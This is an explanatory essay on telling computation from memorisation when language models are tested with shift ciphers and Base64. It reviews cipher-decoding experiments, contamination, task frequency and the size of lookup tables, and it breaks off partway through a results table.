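# Telling computation from recall in tests that use encoded text

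## What encoded-input probes test, and why a correct answer can mislead

An encoded-input probe tests a language model by giving it text in a code, a cipher or an unfamiliar language, or by requiring the answer in one. Evaluators use these probes to find out whether a model can carry out a stated procedure, but a correct answer is weaker evidence of that than it looks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, a leading model of the time, the sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it." in two ciphers. GPT-4 recovered the sentence exactly when every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet (rot-13), but when every letter had been moved 2 places (rot-2), it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

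Decoding rot-2 should be no harder than decoding rot-13. The prompt stated the shift, so GPT-4 only had to count back along the alphabet, and counting 2 places is if anything less work than counting 13. But people on online forums use rot-13 to hide puzzle hints from readers who don't want them, while rot-2 is rare. McCoy and colleagues found the same gap over a larger set of sentences and attribute it to this difference in frequency. GPT-4 did not get rot-13 right by using a general method that worked for any shift, though an evaluator who had tried only rot-13 could easily have thought it did.

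The wrong answer has eight words, as the original does, with the commas and the apostrophe in the same places, and four of its words are correct. This looks like a guess at a plausible sentence with the right length and punctuation, helped by a few correctly decoded letters. Some guesses of this kind will be entirely correct.

GPT-4's failure is out of date and serves here only as an illustration. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that models find rare tasks harder than common ones, not that models cannot do them, and they asked for answers directly even though they knew that step-by-step prompting would raise the scores. By October 2026 people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). One of them, the engineer Carter Church, took six hours to break a coded 1809 letter to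 one of Napoleon's generals with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The letter had gone unsolved for more than 200 years, so presumably no solution was online for the model to store. Recall is harder to rule out in most probes, because their items are short, their encodings are famous, and a stronger model has probably stored more text as well as learned more procedures.

### How the codes work

Base64 is a standard way of writing arbitrary data in 64 printable characters, for systems that accept only plain text. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes the procedure. The encoder takes three bytes at a time, which is 24 bits (zeros and ones), and splits them into four groups of six. Each group represents a number from 0 to 63, which a fixed table converts to a character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63.

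Take the word "Cat". In the usual computer representation of text, its letters are the bytes 01000011, 01100001 and 01110100. Cut into sixes, the same 24 bits give:

| Six bits | 010000 | 110110 | 000101 | 110100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 16 | 54 | 5 | 52 |
| Character | Q | 2 | F | 0 |

In Base64, "Cat" becomes Q2F0. The 2 contains the last two bits of the C and the first four bits of the a, so a decoder can't work one character at a time. It has to put the bits back into groups of eight first.

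Adding a space in front of the word adds a byte (00100000) and moves every letter one place along. The first block of three bytes now holds the space, the C and the a, and the t is left over. The encoder fills out the last group with zero bits and marks the missing bytes with equals signs, giving IENhdA==, in which nothing recognisable remains of Q2F0. With two spaces in front, the string is ICBDYXQ=. With three characters in front, the word starts on a block boundary again and Q2F0 reappears, so "My Cat" is TXkgQ2F0.

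A word can therefore start at any of three positions in the three-byte block, and in two of them the neighbouring characters affect its encoded form. This makes Base64 useful to an evaluator, because memorising that Q2F0 stands for "Cat" doesn't help a model decode IENhdA==, which is "Cat" after a space. A model that regroups the bits can decode both in the same way.

A shift cipher, or Caesar cipher, moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. "Cat" becomes "Dbu" with a shift of 1, "Ecv" with a shift of 2 and "Png" with a shift of 13, which is called rot-13. The English alphabet has 25 such ciphers, each fully described by one number. Applying rot-13 twice restores the original text because 13 is half of 26.

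A shift cipher is one kind of substitution cipher, which replaces each symbol with another according to a fixed table. The table doesn't have to be based on a shift. Atbash, an old cipher, reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z, B becomes Y, and "Cat" becomes "Xzg". An evaluator can also draw a table at random, and then the model has to look up every letter because it can't find the replacement by counting along the alphabet.

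Unlike Base64, all of these ciphers replace a given letter the same way wherever it appears. Evaluators also usually leave spaces, digits and punctuation unchanged. This makes guessing easier, because the length of every word is visible and a one-letter word in English is nearly always "a" or "I".

### What the model receives

Before any of this reaches a language model, software cuts the text into tokens, the chunks that the model reads and writes as single units. A token may be one character, part of a word or a whole word, and averages about four characters of English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A capital letter or a preceding space can change a word's token. In one widely used method, byte-pair encoding, the software starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text, so common words end up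 as one token. A string such as IENhdA== is likely to be split into several tokens, and there is no reason for the splits to match the four-character blocks of Base64.

The model receives each token as an identifying number that doesn't list the token's letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly. To measure how much it learns, Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small classifier on the numerical vectors that represent a model's tokens. The classifier predicted whether a token contained a given letter. It scored 84% with vectors from GPT-J and 75.5% with those from the older GPT-2, compared with 50% for random guessing.

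Tokenization probably does not explain every failure with a cipher. McCoy and colleagues tested their two models on spelling 1,000 single-token words, and GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. Not knowing how words are spelled is therefore a poor explanation for the models' trouble with rot-2, although the test covered real words and a coded sentence consists of fragments like "Ygnn". *CharBench* (2025) reports a similar result for the related task of counting how often a letter occurs in a word, where accuracy depended more on the true count than on how the tokenizer split the word.

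Most of what a model has stored comes from its pretraining data, the large body of text from which it first learns to predict the next token. One example is FineWeb, which Sato and Sasano used for their own small models. Its makers extracted web pages from a public crawl of the internet and filtered them for quality. Such text contains much encoded material. Web developers use Base64 to embed images in pages, and tutorials explain the procedure with worked examples. Forum posts contain rot-13. A model may have been trained on the encoding, explanations of it, and particular encoded strings along with their solutions.

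Evaluators call a test contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes the usual concern, that such a model can score higher than its ability warrants. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the items as contamination. It lists several ways they enter the training data, from copies of a benchmark's own files to blog posts that explain the solutions. Some developers add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank.

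A model's answer also depends on how much it writes first. The intermediate steps it writes before answering are called written reasoning, or chain of thought. For a cipher, these might be a list of letters and their replacements. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested the effect of written reasoning more or less by accident when they tried several prompts on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With ordinary English words and a shift of 6, 40% of its answers were fully correct when the prompt left the form of the reply open, and 11% when it required the finished text alone. Under the open prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings whenever it was decoding. Evaluators can't always inspect such steps, because OpenAI's reasoning models, according to the company, produce tokens before the answer that do not appear in the answer text.

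### Why evaluators use these probes

Part of the attraction is cost. A short program can encode any number of new sentences, and it knows the right answer to each. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, wrote 262 short texts with the help of a language model, ran each through nine ciphers and had 2,358 problems. Scoring is equally simple. An exact-match rule counts an answer as correct only if every character is right, so the evaluator needs no human judge. (It is a common choice well beyond ciphers: of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score.)

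The other reason for encoding the input is to make it harder for the model to answer from memory. A model may answer a question about the grammar of a real language because it has read a grammar book, or a mathematics question because it has read the solution. If the evaluator rewrites the language in an invented spelling, or puts the problem in a form that has never been online, the stored answer should help less, and the model has to rely on what it can work out.

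Musawi and Lu turn both hopes into requirements for a "contamination-resistant" benchmark. It should test a definite ability, change constantly so that having seen old items gives no advantage, and stay equally difficult as it changes, and new items should take almost no resources to produce. They propose the shift cipher as a test that meets all four requirements. This is a convincing defence against leaked items, since no training set can hold every possible sentence in every shift, but the model may still be familiar with the cipher itself. In their own results, GPT-4o did much better with a shift of 3 than with 6 or 9 on ordinary English, which they attribute to shift 3 being more common on the web. They call that contamination too, but it is clearer to keep the word for leaked items and use "task frequency" for how often the model has met the rule, because writing new sentences prevents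 only leakage.

Bean and colleagues use a term from psychological testing, construct validity, for the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about an ability. A score on rot-13 sentences may be a good measure of how well a model decodes rot-13 sentences, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model follows rules in general.

Informal tests can easily lead to conclusions that go further than the results support. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) presents what it acknowledges is a quick test. Sweigart gave several chatbots a single line in rot-13 that asked whether they could understand it and, if so, to use the name Christopher. Models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all replied with the name, and Sweigart concluded that even the fast models understand Caesar ciphers. That may well be true, but the line was ordinary English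 in the most common of the 25 shifts, and a model that had recovered half the letters of "Christopher" could have filled in the rest. The best evidence in the post is DeepSeek's written reasoning, which decodes the message letter by letter, but it covers only a shift whose letter table is widely available online.

*LLMs Understand Base64*, a blog post, reports that chatbots correctly answered "What is 2 + 3?" and "What is the capital of Finland?" when the questions arrived in Base64. It argues that a model that must predict text on pages full of Base64 can either memorise every string or learn the rule, and that learning the rule takes far less capacity. This gives some reason to expect real decoding from a model with enough practice. By the same reasoning, though, GPT-4 should have learned a single rule for all 25 shift ciphers, and it evidently had not. A model can also memorise frequent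 fragments and have only a partial grasp of the rule for everything else. The two questions suit such a model because in Base64 both begin with the same ten characters, V2hhdCBpcy, as does every message that opens with "What is" and a space.

More examples of the same kind would not help much, because a model would probably answer them correctly whether it decoded them or remembered the answers. Before running the test, the evaluator has to work out which inputs a model would get right by computing the answer but wrong by recalling one.

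## The rival explanations of a correct answer and what each predicts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the word "fgnl", says that the cipher is rot-13, and gets the answer "stay". The model may have moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but it could have reached the same answer in at least four other ways.

### Five ways to reach the same answer

The model may have stored the whole string. "Hello World" in Base64 is SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=, and enough tutorials print the two together for a model to learn them as a pair. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation in roughly this sense, as the near-exact reproduction of a token sequence from earlier text, which usually survives only small changes to the wording. Recall may be looser than that. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes evidence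 that they can piece together an answer from several partly overlapping sequences.

A model can also store short pieces of encoded text with their decodings and combine them. In rot-13 "the" is always "gur", so a model with a few thousand such pairs could decode sentences that have never been online. Such a model would do worse on unusual words. McCoy and colleagues give the example of "time" and "emit", which contain the same four letters and need the same shifts, although the encoded form of "time" is probably more common in training data.

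Such a lookup table might work by approximate matching. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an English–French translator that files words by the pairs of letters in them. It has no entry for "kitty", so it uses the closest match, "kitten", and returns "chaton". That is a good translation, but in a cipher the nearest match is often wrong. For example, rot-13 encodes "these" as "gurfr" and "those" as "gubfr", and a model that retrieves the closest stored word could easily confuse them.

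Guessing needs no stored copy of the coded text at all. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule, by which the most probable message is the one that maximises

P(coded text | message) × P(message).

With a known cipher the first factor should be 1 for the correct message and 0 for every other, so it shouldn't matter how common the message is. But if a model has an imperfect grasp of the cipher, several messages remain possible. Say it has decoded "s", "t" and "a", and for the last letter its decoding favours "z" over "y" by four to one. If "stay" is a thousand times as common as "staz", the combined odds are 250 to 1 for "stay", which is correct only if the evaluator encoded "stay" rather than "staz". McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models perform this calculation, only that their answers should look as if they did. GPT-4's line about cake, in answer to a rot-2 message, is consistent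 with this.

Another explanation is real skill that is limited to one encoding. A model may be able to decode any rot-13 text, including nonsense, but not rot-12. Nwadike and colleagues describe how practice could produce this, using the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. A model that has seen three of these problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only what they call "muscle memory" to solve the next one.

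The remaining explanation, which evaluators usually hope for, is a procedure that works on any valid input. Moving each letter back *n* places is such a procedure, because it works for every *n* and every word.

| Explanation | Accuracy at different shifts | Likely and unlikely text | Longer text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of the whole string | High only for coded strings that are online, so mostly at 13 | Near zero for any new text | Little effect if the string is famous |
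| Lookup table for chunks | High at common shifts | Lower for text with rare chunks | Falls, because every chunk must be in the table |
| Guess from partial decoding | Depends on how many letters the model can decode | Rises steeply with likelihood | More context for the guess, but more places to go wrong |
| Skill in one practised encoding | High at 13 and perhaps a few others | No difference | Slow fall from slips |
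| General procedure | Flat, or lowest at 13 if each place moved is a chance to slip | No difference | Flat, or a slow fall from slips |

### The four processes of Prabhakar and colleagues

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) considers four processes a model might use when it decodes a shift cipher with written reasoning. Symbolic reasoning applies exact rules, so accuracy should be 100% at every shift. Noisy reasoning applies the same rules but sometimes gets an operation wrong, so accuracy should fall as the number of operations rises. A model that relies on memorisation handles tasks it met in training but does not generalise to new ones, so its accuracy should be far higher at a shift of 13 than at other shifts. Probabilistic reasoning chooses the most probable output given the input, so accuracy should rise with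 the likelihood of the correct answer.

In their scheme, symbolic reasoning is the general procedure carried out without slips, noisy reasoning is the same procedure with slips, and probabilistic reasoning is the guess. Memorisation covers recall of whole strings, recall of chunks and practice with a particular encoding. Grouping these three suits their purpose, since all of them should produce a peak in accuracy at a shift of 13. An evaluator who is designing a test has reason to separate them, because each needs a different remedy. New sentences prevent recall of whole strings, but a model can still use a memorised table of common words. Random letters make that table useless, but a model with enough practice in rot-13 can still decode them, and only a change of encoding will show that its skill is limited to rot-13.

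Prabhakar and colleagues found signs of noise, memorisation and probability together in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. They stress that a model can use several of these processes at once, so an evaluator should expect a measured curve to reflect a mixture of them.

### What slips alone would produce

Noisy reasoning makes a prediction precise enough to calculate. Let *e* be the chance of an error each time the model moves one place along the alphabet. A shift of *k* can be undone by moving *k* places back or 26 − *k* places forward, and a model that takes the shorter way makes min(*k*, 26 − *k*) moves for each letter. If errors are independent and never cancel out, it decodes a word of *L* letters correctly with probability

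(1 − *e*)^(*L* × min(*k*, 26 − *k*)).

For a word of seven letters and an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Shift | 1 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the shorter way | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Always moving back | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A recovery at the highest shifts is therefore a sign that the model uses both directions. Changing the error rate makes the valley deeper or shallower but leaves its lowest point at 13, so a peak at 13 must have another cause.

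Practice is the obvious explanation for higher accuracy on rot-13. A model that has stored the 26 letter pairs replaces 13 moves with a single lookup, and if it made errors as often per lookup as per move, it would decode 93% of seven-letter words. The symmetry of the alphabet at 13 may be a second cause. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes moved the right number of places in the wrong direction, which gives a wrong letter at most shifts but the correct one at 13. To separate the two causes, an evaluator could write out a shuffled alphabet and ask for shifts of 12 and 13 along it. The model would have had no practice with either, so higher accuracy at 13 would suggest that symmetry contributes.

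The formula also implies that exact-match scores fall quickly as texts get longer. At a shift of 12, the model that decodes 43% of seven-letter words would decode 18% of fourteen-letter words and fewer than 1% of 40-letter sentences. A model with a sound procedure and a 1% error rate can therefore score near zero on long passages, so evaluators should also test short strings before concluding that a model lacks the procedure.

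The model is limited because it assumes counting. A program that converts letters to numbers, subtracts the shift and converts back does the same amount of work at every shift. A language model that worked this way would be equally accurate at every shift, and its accuracy would fall only as the text got longer. So a valley at 13 is good evidence of counting with slips, but the lack of one is not evidence against a general procedure.

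### How large a lookup table would have to be

The usual way to guard against recall is to test with random strings, which rules out recall of whole strings. There are about 9.5 × 10^16 strings of 12 letters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, learned from 2 trillion tokens. Even a training set a thousand times larger would have far fewer tokens than there are such strings, so a model that decodes a fresh random string has almost certainly not stored it.

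A model may still have stored the pieces of the encoded text. A byte has 256 possible values, so a table of every three-byte block in Base64 needs 256³ = 16,777,216 rows. Plain English text uses 95 printable characters, so it needs only 95³ = 857,375 rows. A large neural network could plausibly hold that many. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned random labels for millions of items, where there was no rule to find.

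*Base64Bench* tests how well language models encode and decode Base64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, encoded strings of about 130 random characters perfectly 42% of the time, without written reasoning or tools. *Base64Bench* concludes that the model is doing something algorithmic, beyond recalling memorised encodings of particular tokens. The result does rule out recall of whole strings, but the model could still have recalled the encoding of each three-character block. A string of 130 characters has 44 blocks, and a memorised table that was right for 98% of blocks would get all 44 right about 41% of the time. If the characters were letters and digits, the complete table would have only 238,328 rows.

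Much smaller tables would be enough. A diagram in Josefsson's standard shows that each output character depends on at most two of the three input bytes. For example, "Cat" becomes Q2F0 and "Car" becomes Q2Fy, and the first two characters would be the same whatever the third letter was. A model could therefore encode every printable text with one table for each of the four output positions. These tables would have 95, 9,025, 9,025 and 95 rows, or 18,240 altogether. Each decoded byte depends on two Base64 characters, so three tables of 4,096 (64²) rows each would be enough for decoding. Shift ciphers need only 650 rows, 26 letters for each of 25 shifts.

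Whether a model with such a table has memorised the answers or learned the algorithm depends partly on how those terms are defined. Yetman points out that a lookup table can implement any finite function, but that tables are typically limited to returning what someone has put in them. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 13. By that standard, a table of common English blocks is memorisation, because it fails on rare blocks. The 18,240-row table has no such gap, since the model can apply it block by block to a text of any length.

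The official procedure for Base64 includes a table of 64 characters, and people who add long columns of figures rely on memorised sums of single digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do something similar. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports internal features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, lists algorithms among the things that a model can memorise. It seems most sensible to count a small table as part of a procedure when it is complete and the model combines its entries correctly for inputs of any length. A table with gaps should count as recall wherever the evaluator's claim covers inputs that need the missing entries.

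### What counts as a genuine ability

Researchers disagree about whether a sharp line separates recall from computation. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark for the effect of memory on reasoning, calls it an open question how much of models' performance comes from abstract reasoning, pattern matching or memorised facts.

On the strict view, a model has an ability only if it applies a general rule that works on any valid input. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument in 1981, as Millière and Buckner recount. He imagined a machine that converses like an adult by looking up answers that a large team has written in advance for every possible question. Most philosophers agree that the machine would not be intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) summarises the sceptical position of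 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who calls actual models "universal approximate retrievers". Part of the evidence is that models decoded some shifts very accurately and others very poorly. This is good evidence that those models lacked a single rule for all shifts, but it doesn't show that they computed nothing, since a model that could compute only rot-13 would have the same uneven scores.

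Some experimental evidence supports a sharp line between recall and computation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed point, like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, then learned a general algorithm and discarded the memorised part. Decoding a shift cipher is the same kind of arithmetic, with 26 letters in place of the hours. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) cites such abrupt transitions as evidence that the two are distinct solutions, with no continuum between them.

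Others treat genuine ability as a matter of degree. Prabhakar and colleagues take what they call a middle ground, in which a model's behaviour shows both memorisation and a noisy kind of reasoning. They suggest that GPT-4 may reach its final answer for rot-13 in two ways, from the letters it has just written out and directly from the coded word, and that it may weigh both. Millière and Buckner argue that models can blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce new outputs, and they recommend treating pure recall as the null hypothesis.

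These positions conflict less than they seem to. A network may contain separate mechanisms for recall and computation, as the modular-addition experiment suggests, and still draw on both for a single answer. The strict view also has to allow for some errors, since people who know long multiplication still get some products wrong. But it can reasonably require that the errors not depend on things irrelevant to the rule, such as whether the message is common. If a model decodes 90% of ordinary words and 60% of nonsense words of the same length, its ability goes beyond recall but falls short of a general rule that works equally well on any word. Reporting both figures describes that ability better than calling it "genuine" or "not genuine".

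Nwadike and colleagues set an even stricter standard. They reserve "reasoning" for search, in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what earlier steps found. Breaking a cipher with an unknown shift would count as reasoning if the model tried one shift after another until words appeared, but decoding with a given shift would not, even if the model did it perfectly, because the rule fixes every step in advance. Encoded-text tests that state the rule therefore test whether a model can carry out a procedure, which is a narrower ability than reasoning in this sense.

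### Observations that separate the explanations

Two kinds of edit can help distinguish these explanations. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies both to mathematics questions. A small edit that alters the meaning should change the answer of a model that reasons but not of one that recalls, while a paraphrase should reduce the accuracy only of the model that recalls. For a cipher, the evaluator can change "We meet at noon" to "We meet at moon" before encoding it. A model that answers "noon" has either recalled the familiar sentence or guessed it. In place of a paraphrase, the evaluator can encode the original sentence with a different shift, or put a space in front of it and encode it in Base64. This prevents the model from recalling the coded string, but it could still guess the message because the sentence is just as likely as before.

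Random letters remove the help that a guesser gets from likely words, and a rare shift removes most of the advantage of practice. A model that passes a test with both could in principle still be recalling the 650 letter pairs (26 letters for each of 25 shifts). The evaluator can exclude this too by drawing a substitution table at random and printing it in the prompt. There are about 4 × 10^26 such tables, so the model has to use the one it is given.

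The explanations also predict different errors. A model with gaps in its chunk table should fail on the same block wherever it appears, while slips should be scattered over all blocks. Guesses err toward ordinary text, changing "staz" to "stay" much more often than the reverse.

Some explanations, such as a complete table and a calculation, predict the same answers on every input. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that interventions inside the network can still distinguish them. If one component serves all the inputs that follow a rule, altering it should change all their answers, whereas altering one stored pair should change only one. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Varying the shift while keeping the words the same doesn't require that access, only a short program.

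## Varying how common the encoding is: shift ciphers

If a model decodes rot-13 better than rot-12, this is probably because it saw more rot-13 in training, since the two ciphers take almost the same number of steps. The developers of the leading models keep their training data secret, so evaluators can't check this directly and have to use other evidence to estimate how common each shift was.

### Estimating task frequency

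The usual evidence for how common each shift is comes from a public collection of web text. McCoy and colleagues used C4, a cleaned copy of a web crawl that Google researchers made for training language models. They searched it for "shift cipher", "Caesar cipher", "rot" followed by each number from 1 to 25, and two phrases used to explain rot-1 and rot-25 ("the next letter in the alphabet" and "the previous letter in the alphabet"). They then checked the hits by hand, since many had nothing to do with ciphers. For example, ROT2 is also a gene, and rot-5 is a way of encoding digits. They counted each document only once. Rot-13 was the most common shift, and rot-1 and rot-3 were the next most common. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2 and over 100 times as common as rot-12.

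McCoy and colleagues list several weaknesses of the count. It measures how often people mention a shift, but a model presumably learns a cipher from examples of encoded text. A history of Julius Caesar may be counted because it mentions his shift of 3, even if it contains no encoded text, while a forum post with a long paragraph in rot-13 may be missed because it never names the cipher. The true ratio of rot-13 to rot-2 could therefore be larger than 60 to 1. C4 may also differ from the secret training data. Its text comes from an April 2019 crawl, and its makers removed every page with a curly bracket to exclude program code, so it probably lacks many programs that implement ciphers.

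One check is to repeat the count in a second corpus. McCoy and colleagues did this for four versions of Pig Latin, a language game in which players move the opening consonants of a word to its end and add "ay". The versions differ only in what they add to words that start with a vowel. They had 32, 22, 12 and 9 instances in C4, and 68, 46, 26 and 8 in the Pile, another public corpus. The order is the same and the proportions are similar. These counts are too small to show fine differences in frequency, but an evaluator usually needs to know only that one task is many times as common as another.

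Searching for the coded text itself would come closer to measuring what a model learns from. McCoy and colleagues tried this with common words but gave up because too many coded words coincide with other strings. In rot-25, for example, "stop" becomes "rsno", and RSNO is the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. Longer strings should reduce the problem. "There is" becomes "gurer vf" in rot-13 and "vjgtg ku" in rot-2, and neither is likely to appear by accident. Tools such as infini-gram, a search engine that counts strings of any length in public corpora of up to trillions of tokens, make it practical to look up many phrases in all 25 shifts. But an exact search misses the same phrase with different capitals or a line break, and it counts every copy of a duplicated page, although a developer may have removed the duplicates before training. A count of zero for a rare shift also doesn't show that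 the model's training data contained no other text in that shift.

An evaluator can test a model whose training data is public, such as one of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and count how often each shift appears in that data instead of guessing. The count may still miss some examples if the evaluator searches only the pretraining data, because developers can add generated puzzles at later stages of training. Models with open data also tend to be weaker than the leading ones, and an evaluator can't measure the effect of frequency on a model that can't decode any shift.

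Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, take a different approach and question the model itself. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced each one. A random string fits every shift equally well, so any steady preference must come from the model. For each string they recorded the log-odds of every shift against a reference shift. If *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the log-odds of one shift over *m* strings, their estimate of the model's preference for it works out as

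(*y*₁ + … + *y*ₘ) / (*m* + *c*),

which is the average log-odds, pulled towards zero by a constant *c*.

All three models gave some shifts clearly more often than others. Google's two Gemma 3 models mostly gave a few low shifts, and most of the larger model's answers were at or near a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. The answers from Meta's Llama 3.2 were more spread out and included more high shifts. These results are an uncertain guide to how common each shift is. A model may name 3 because textbooks do, or because 3 is a common number, without being any better at decoding text shifted by 3. The method is probably most useful for choosing which shifts to test.

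### GPT-4 without written reasoning

With their C4 counts in hand, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 shifts. They encoded the same 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices in each shift. The prompt named the shift and gave one example, and the models had to answer directly. The share of sentences that each model got right was:

| Model | Rot-1 | Rot-2 | Rot-3 | Rot-13 | The other 21 shifts |
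| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.76 | about 0.5 | below 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

GPT-4 could decode shifts of one and three places but not two, which is hard to explain if it was counting along the alphabet. The three shifts it could decode are also the three most common in C4, so the obvious explanation is that it had more training on them.

The wrong answers support this. McCoy and colleagues measured their edit distance from the correct sentences, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. For rot-13, GPT-4's wrong answers were 3.4 edits away on average, so most were close to correct. For rot-10, the average was 68.4. GPT-4 answered one rot-10 sentence with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" and another with a motivational saying. A model that made a few slips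 in a sound procedure would not give such answers, so GPT-4 seems to have had no working procedure for rot-10 when it had to answer at once.

Rot-13 is much the commonest shift in C4, yet GPT-4 decoded fewer sentences in it than in rot-1 or rot-3. This result doesn't fit a simple account based on frequency. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained more tutorials and fewer forum posts than C4, and rot-1 and rot-3 are common in tutorials. The three scores also fall as the number of places to move increases, so GPT-4 may have combined practice with some error-prone counting.

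Accuracy was close to zero on all 22 rare shifts, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy rises steadily with frequency. The Pig Latin versions give better evidence. They differ by only a letter or so in words that start with a vowel, yet GPT-4's accuracy at translating English into them rose with their frequency, from 0.23 to 0.42. Sorting provides a control, because the two orders differ greatly in frequency for words but not for numbers. "In alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as "in reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. For numbers, "descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "ascending order", and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82%.

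Even with rot-13, GPT-4's accuracy depended on the text being decoded. It decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences in which McCoy and colleagues had swapped in unlikely words and then shuffled the word order. A high score on a common shift therefore reflects both practice with the cipher and the output probability (how likely the correct answer is as ordinary text).

### Adding written reasoning

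Prabhakar and colleagues designed their experiment to vary frequency, output probability and the number of steps separately. They built seven-letter words from a three-letter token that can start a word and a four-letter token that can't, so that every word was two tokens long for GPT-4. They then ranked the words by the probability GPT-2 gave them after the phrase "The word is", and formed five bins at equal steps of log-probability. The most likely bin contains words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the least likely contains nonsense such as "xcbrouw". With 100 test words per bin and 25 shifts, there were 12,500 coded words for each prompt. The design controls the number of tokens in the answers but not in the coded words, which may break into different numbers of tokens at different shifts.

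They compared four prompts, each with a worked example:

| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to write | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The decoded word only | Zero at most shifts |
| Letter by letter | Each coded letter and its replacement, then the word | 32% on average |
| Arithmetic | Each letter's position in the alphabet, a subtraction and the new letter, then the word | Higher than letter by letter, but far from perfect |
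| Numbers only | The same subtractions on a list of numbers, with no letters | Nearly perfect |

Like the cipher, the number task requires subtracting the shift and wrapping around to the other end when the result is below zero. GPT-4 could evidently do this at every shift, so arithmetic did not cause its difficulty with letters. Even with the arithmetic prompt, where it had the position of every letter available, it made many more mistakes than with numbers alone. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was not simply following the rule when it decoded letters, since a model doing so should have scored almost perfectly there too. This seems right, although the comparison is imperfect because the model receives a list of numbers as separate items but has to split a coded word into letters first.

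With either kind of written reasoning over letters, accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. This pattern would be expected if the model counted through the alphabet and sometimes made mistakes, but accuracy also peaked sharply at 13. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B had similar accuracy curves.

To test these patterns together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from several measurements at once:

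log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*I* + *b*₂*O* + *b*₃*F* + *b*₄*k* + *b*₅ min(*k*, 26 − *k*)

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *I* the log-probability of the coded word, *O* the log-probability of the correct answer, *F* the frequency of the shift in C4, and *k* the shift itself. *O* should matter if the model guesses likely words, *F* if it relies on memory, and the last term if it counts in the shorter direction and sometimes makes mistakes. The term *k* alone covers a model that only counts backwards, and *I* is a control. All the predictors except *I* had a significant effect, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵.

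That p-value overstates the evidence for an effect of frequency. The regression treats every answer as a separate observation, but there are only 25 shifts, and rot-13 is far more frequent than any other. Rot-1 and rot-3 are also common, but they add little evidence because they are easy too. The case for memory therefore rests mainly on whether performance is better on rot-13 than on its neighbours, and testing ten times as many words would not change that.

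The written steps give a closer look at that one shift. Prabhakar and colleagues checked whether the letters that GPT-4 wrote down were all correct, and separately whether its final answer was. These are the counts out of 100 words under the letter-by-letter prompt:

| Letters written down | Final answer | Rot-4, likely words | Rot-4, unlikely words | Rot-13, likely words | Rot-13, unlikely words |
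| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
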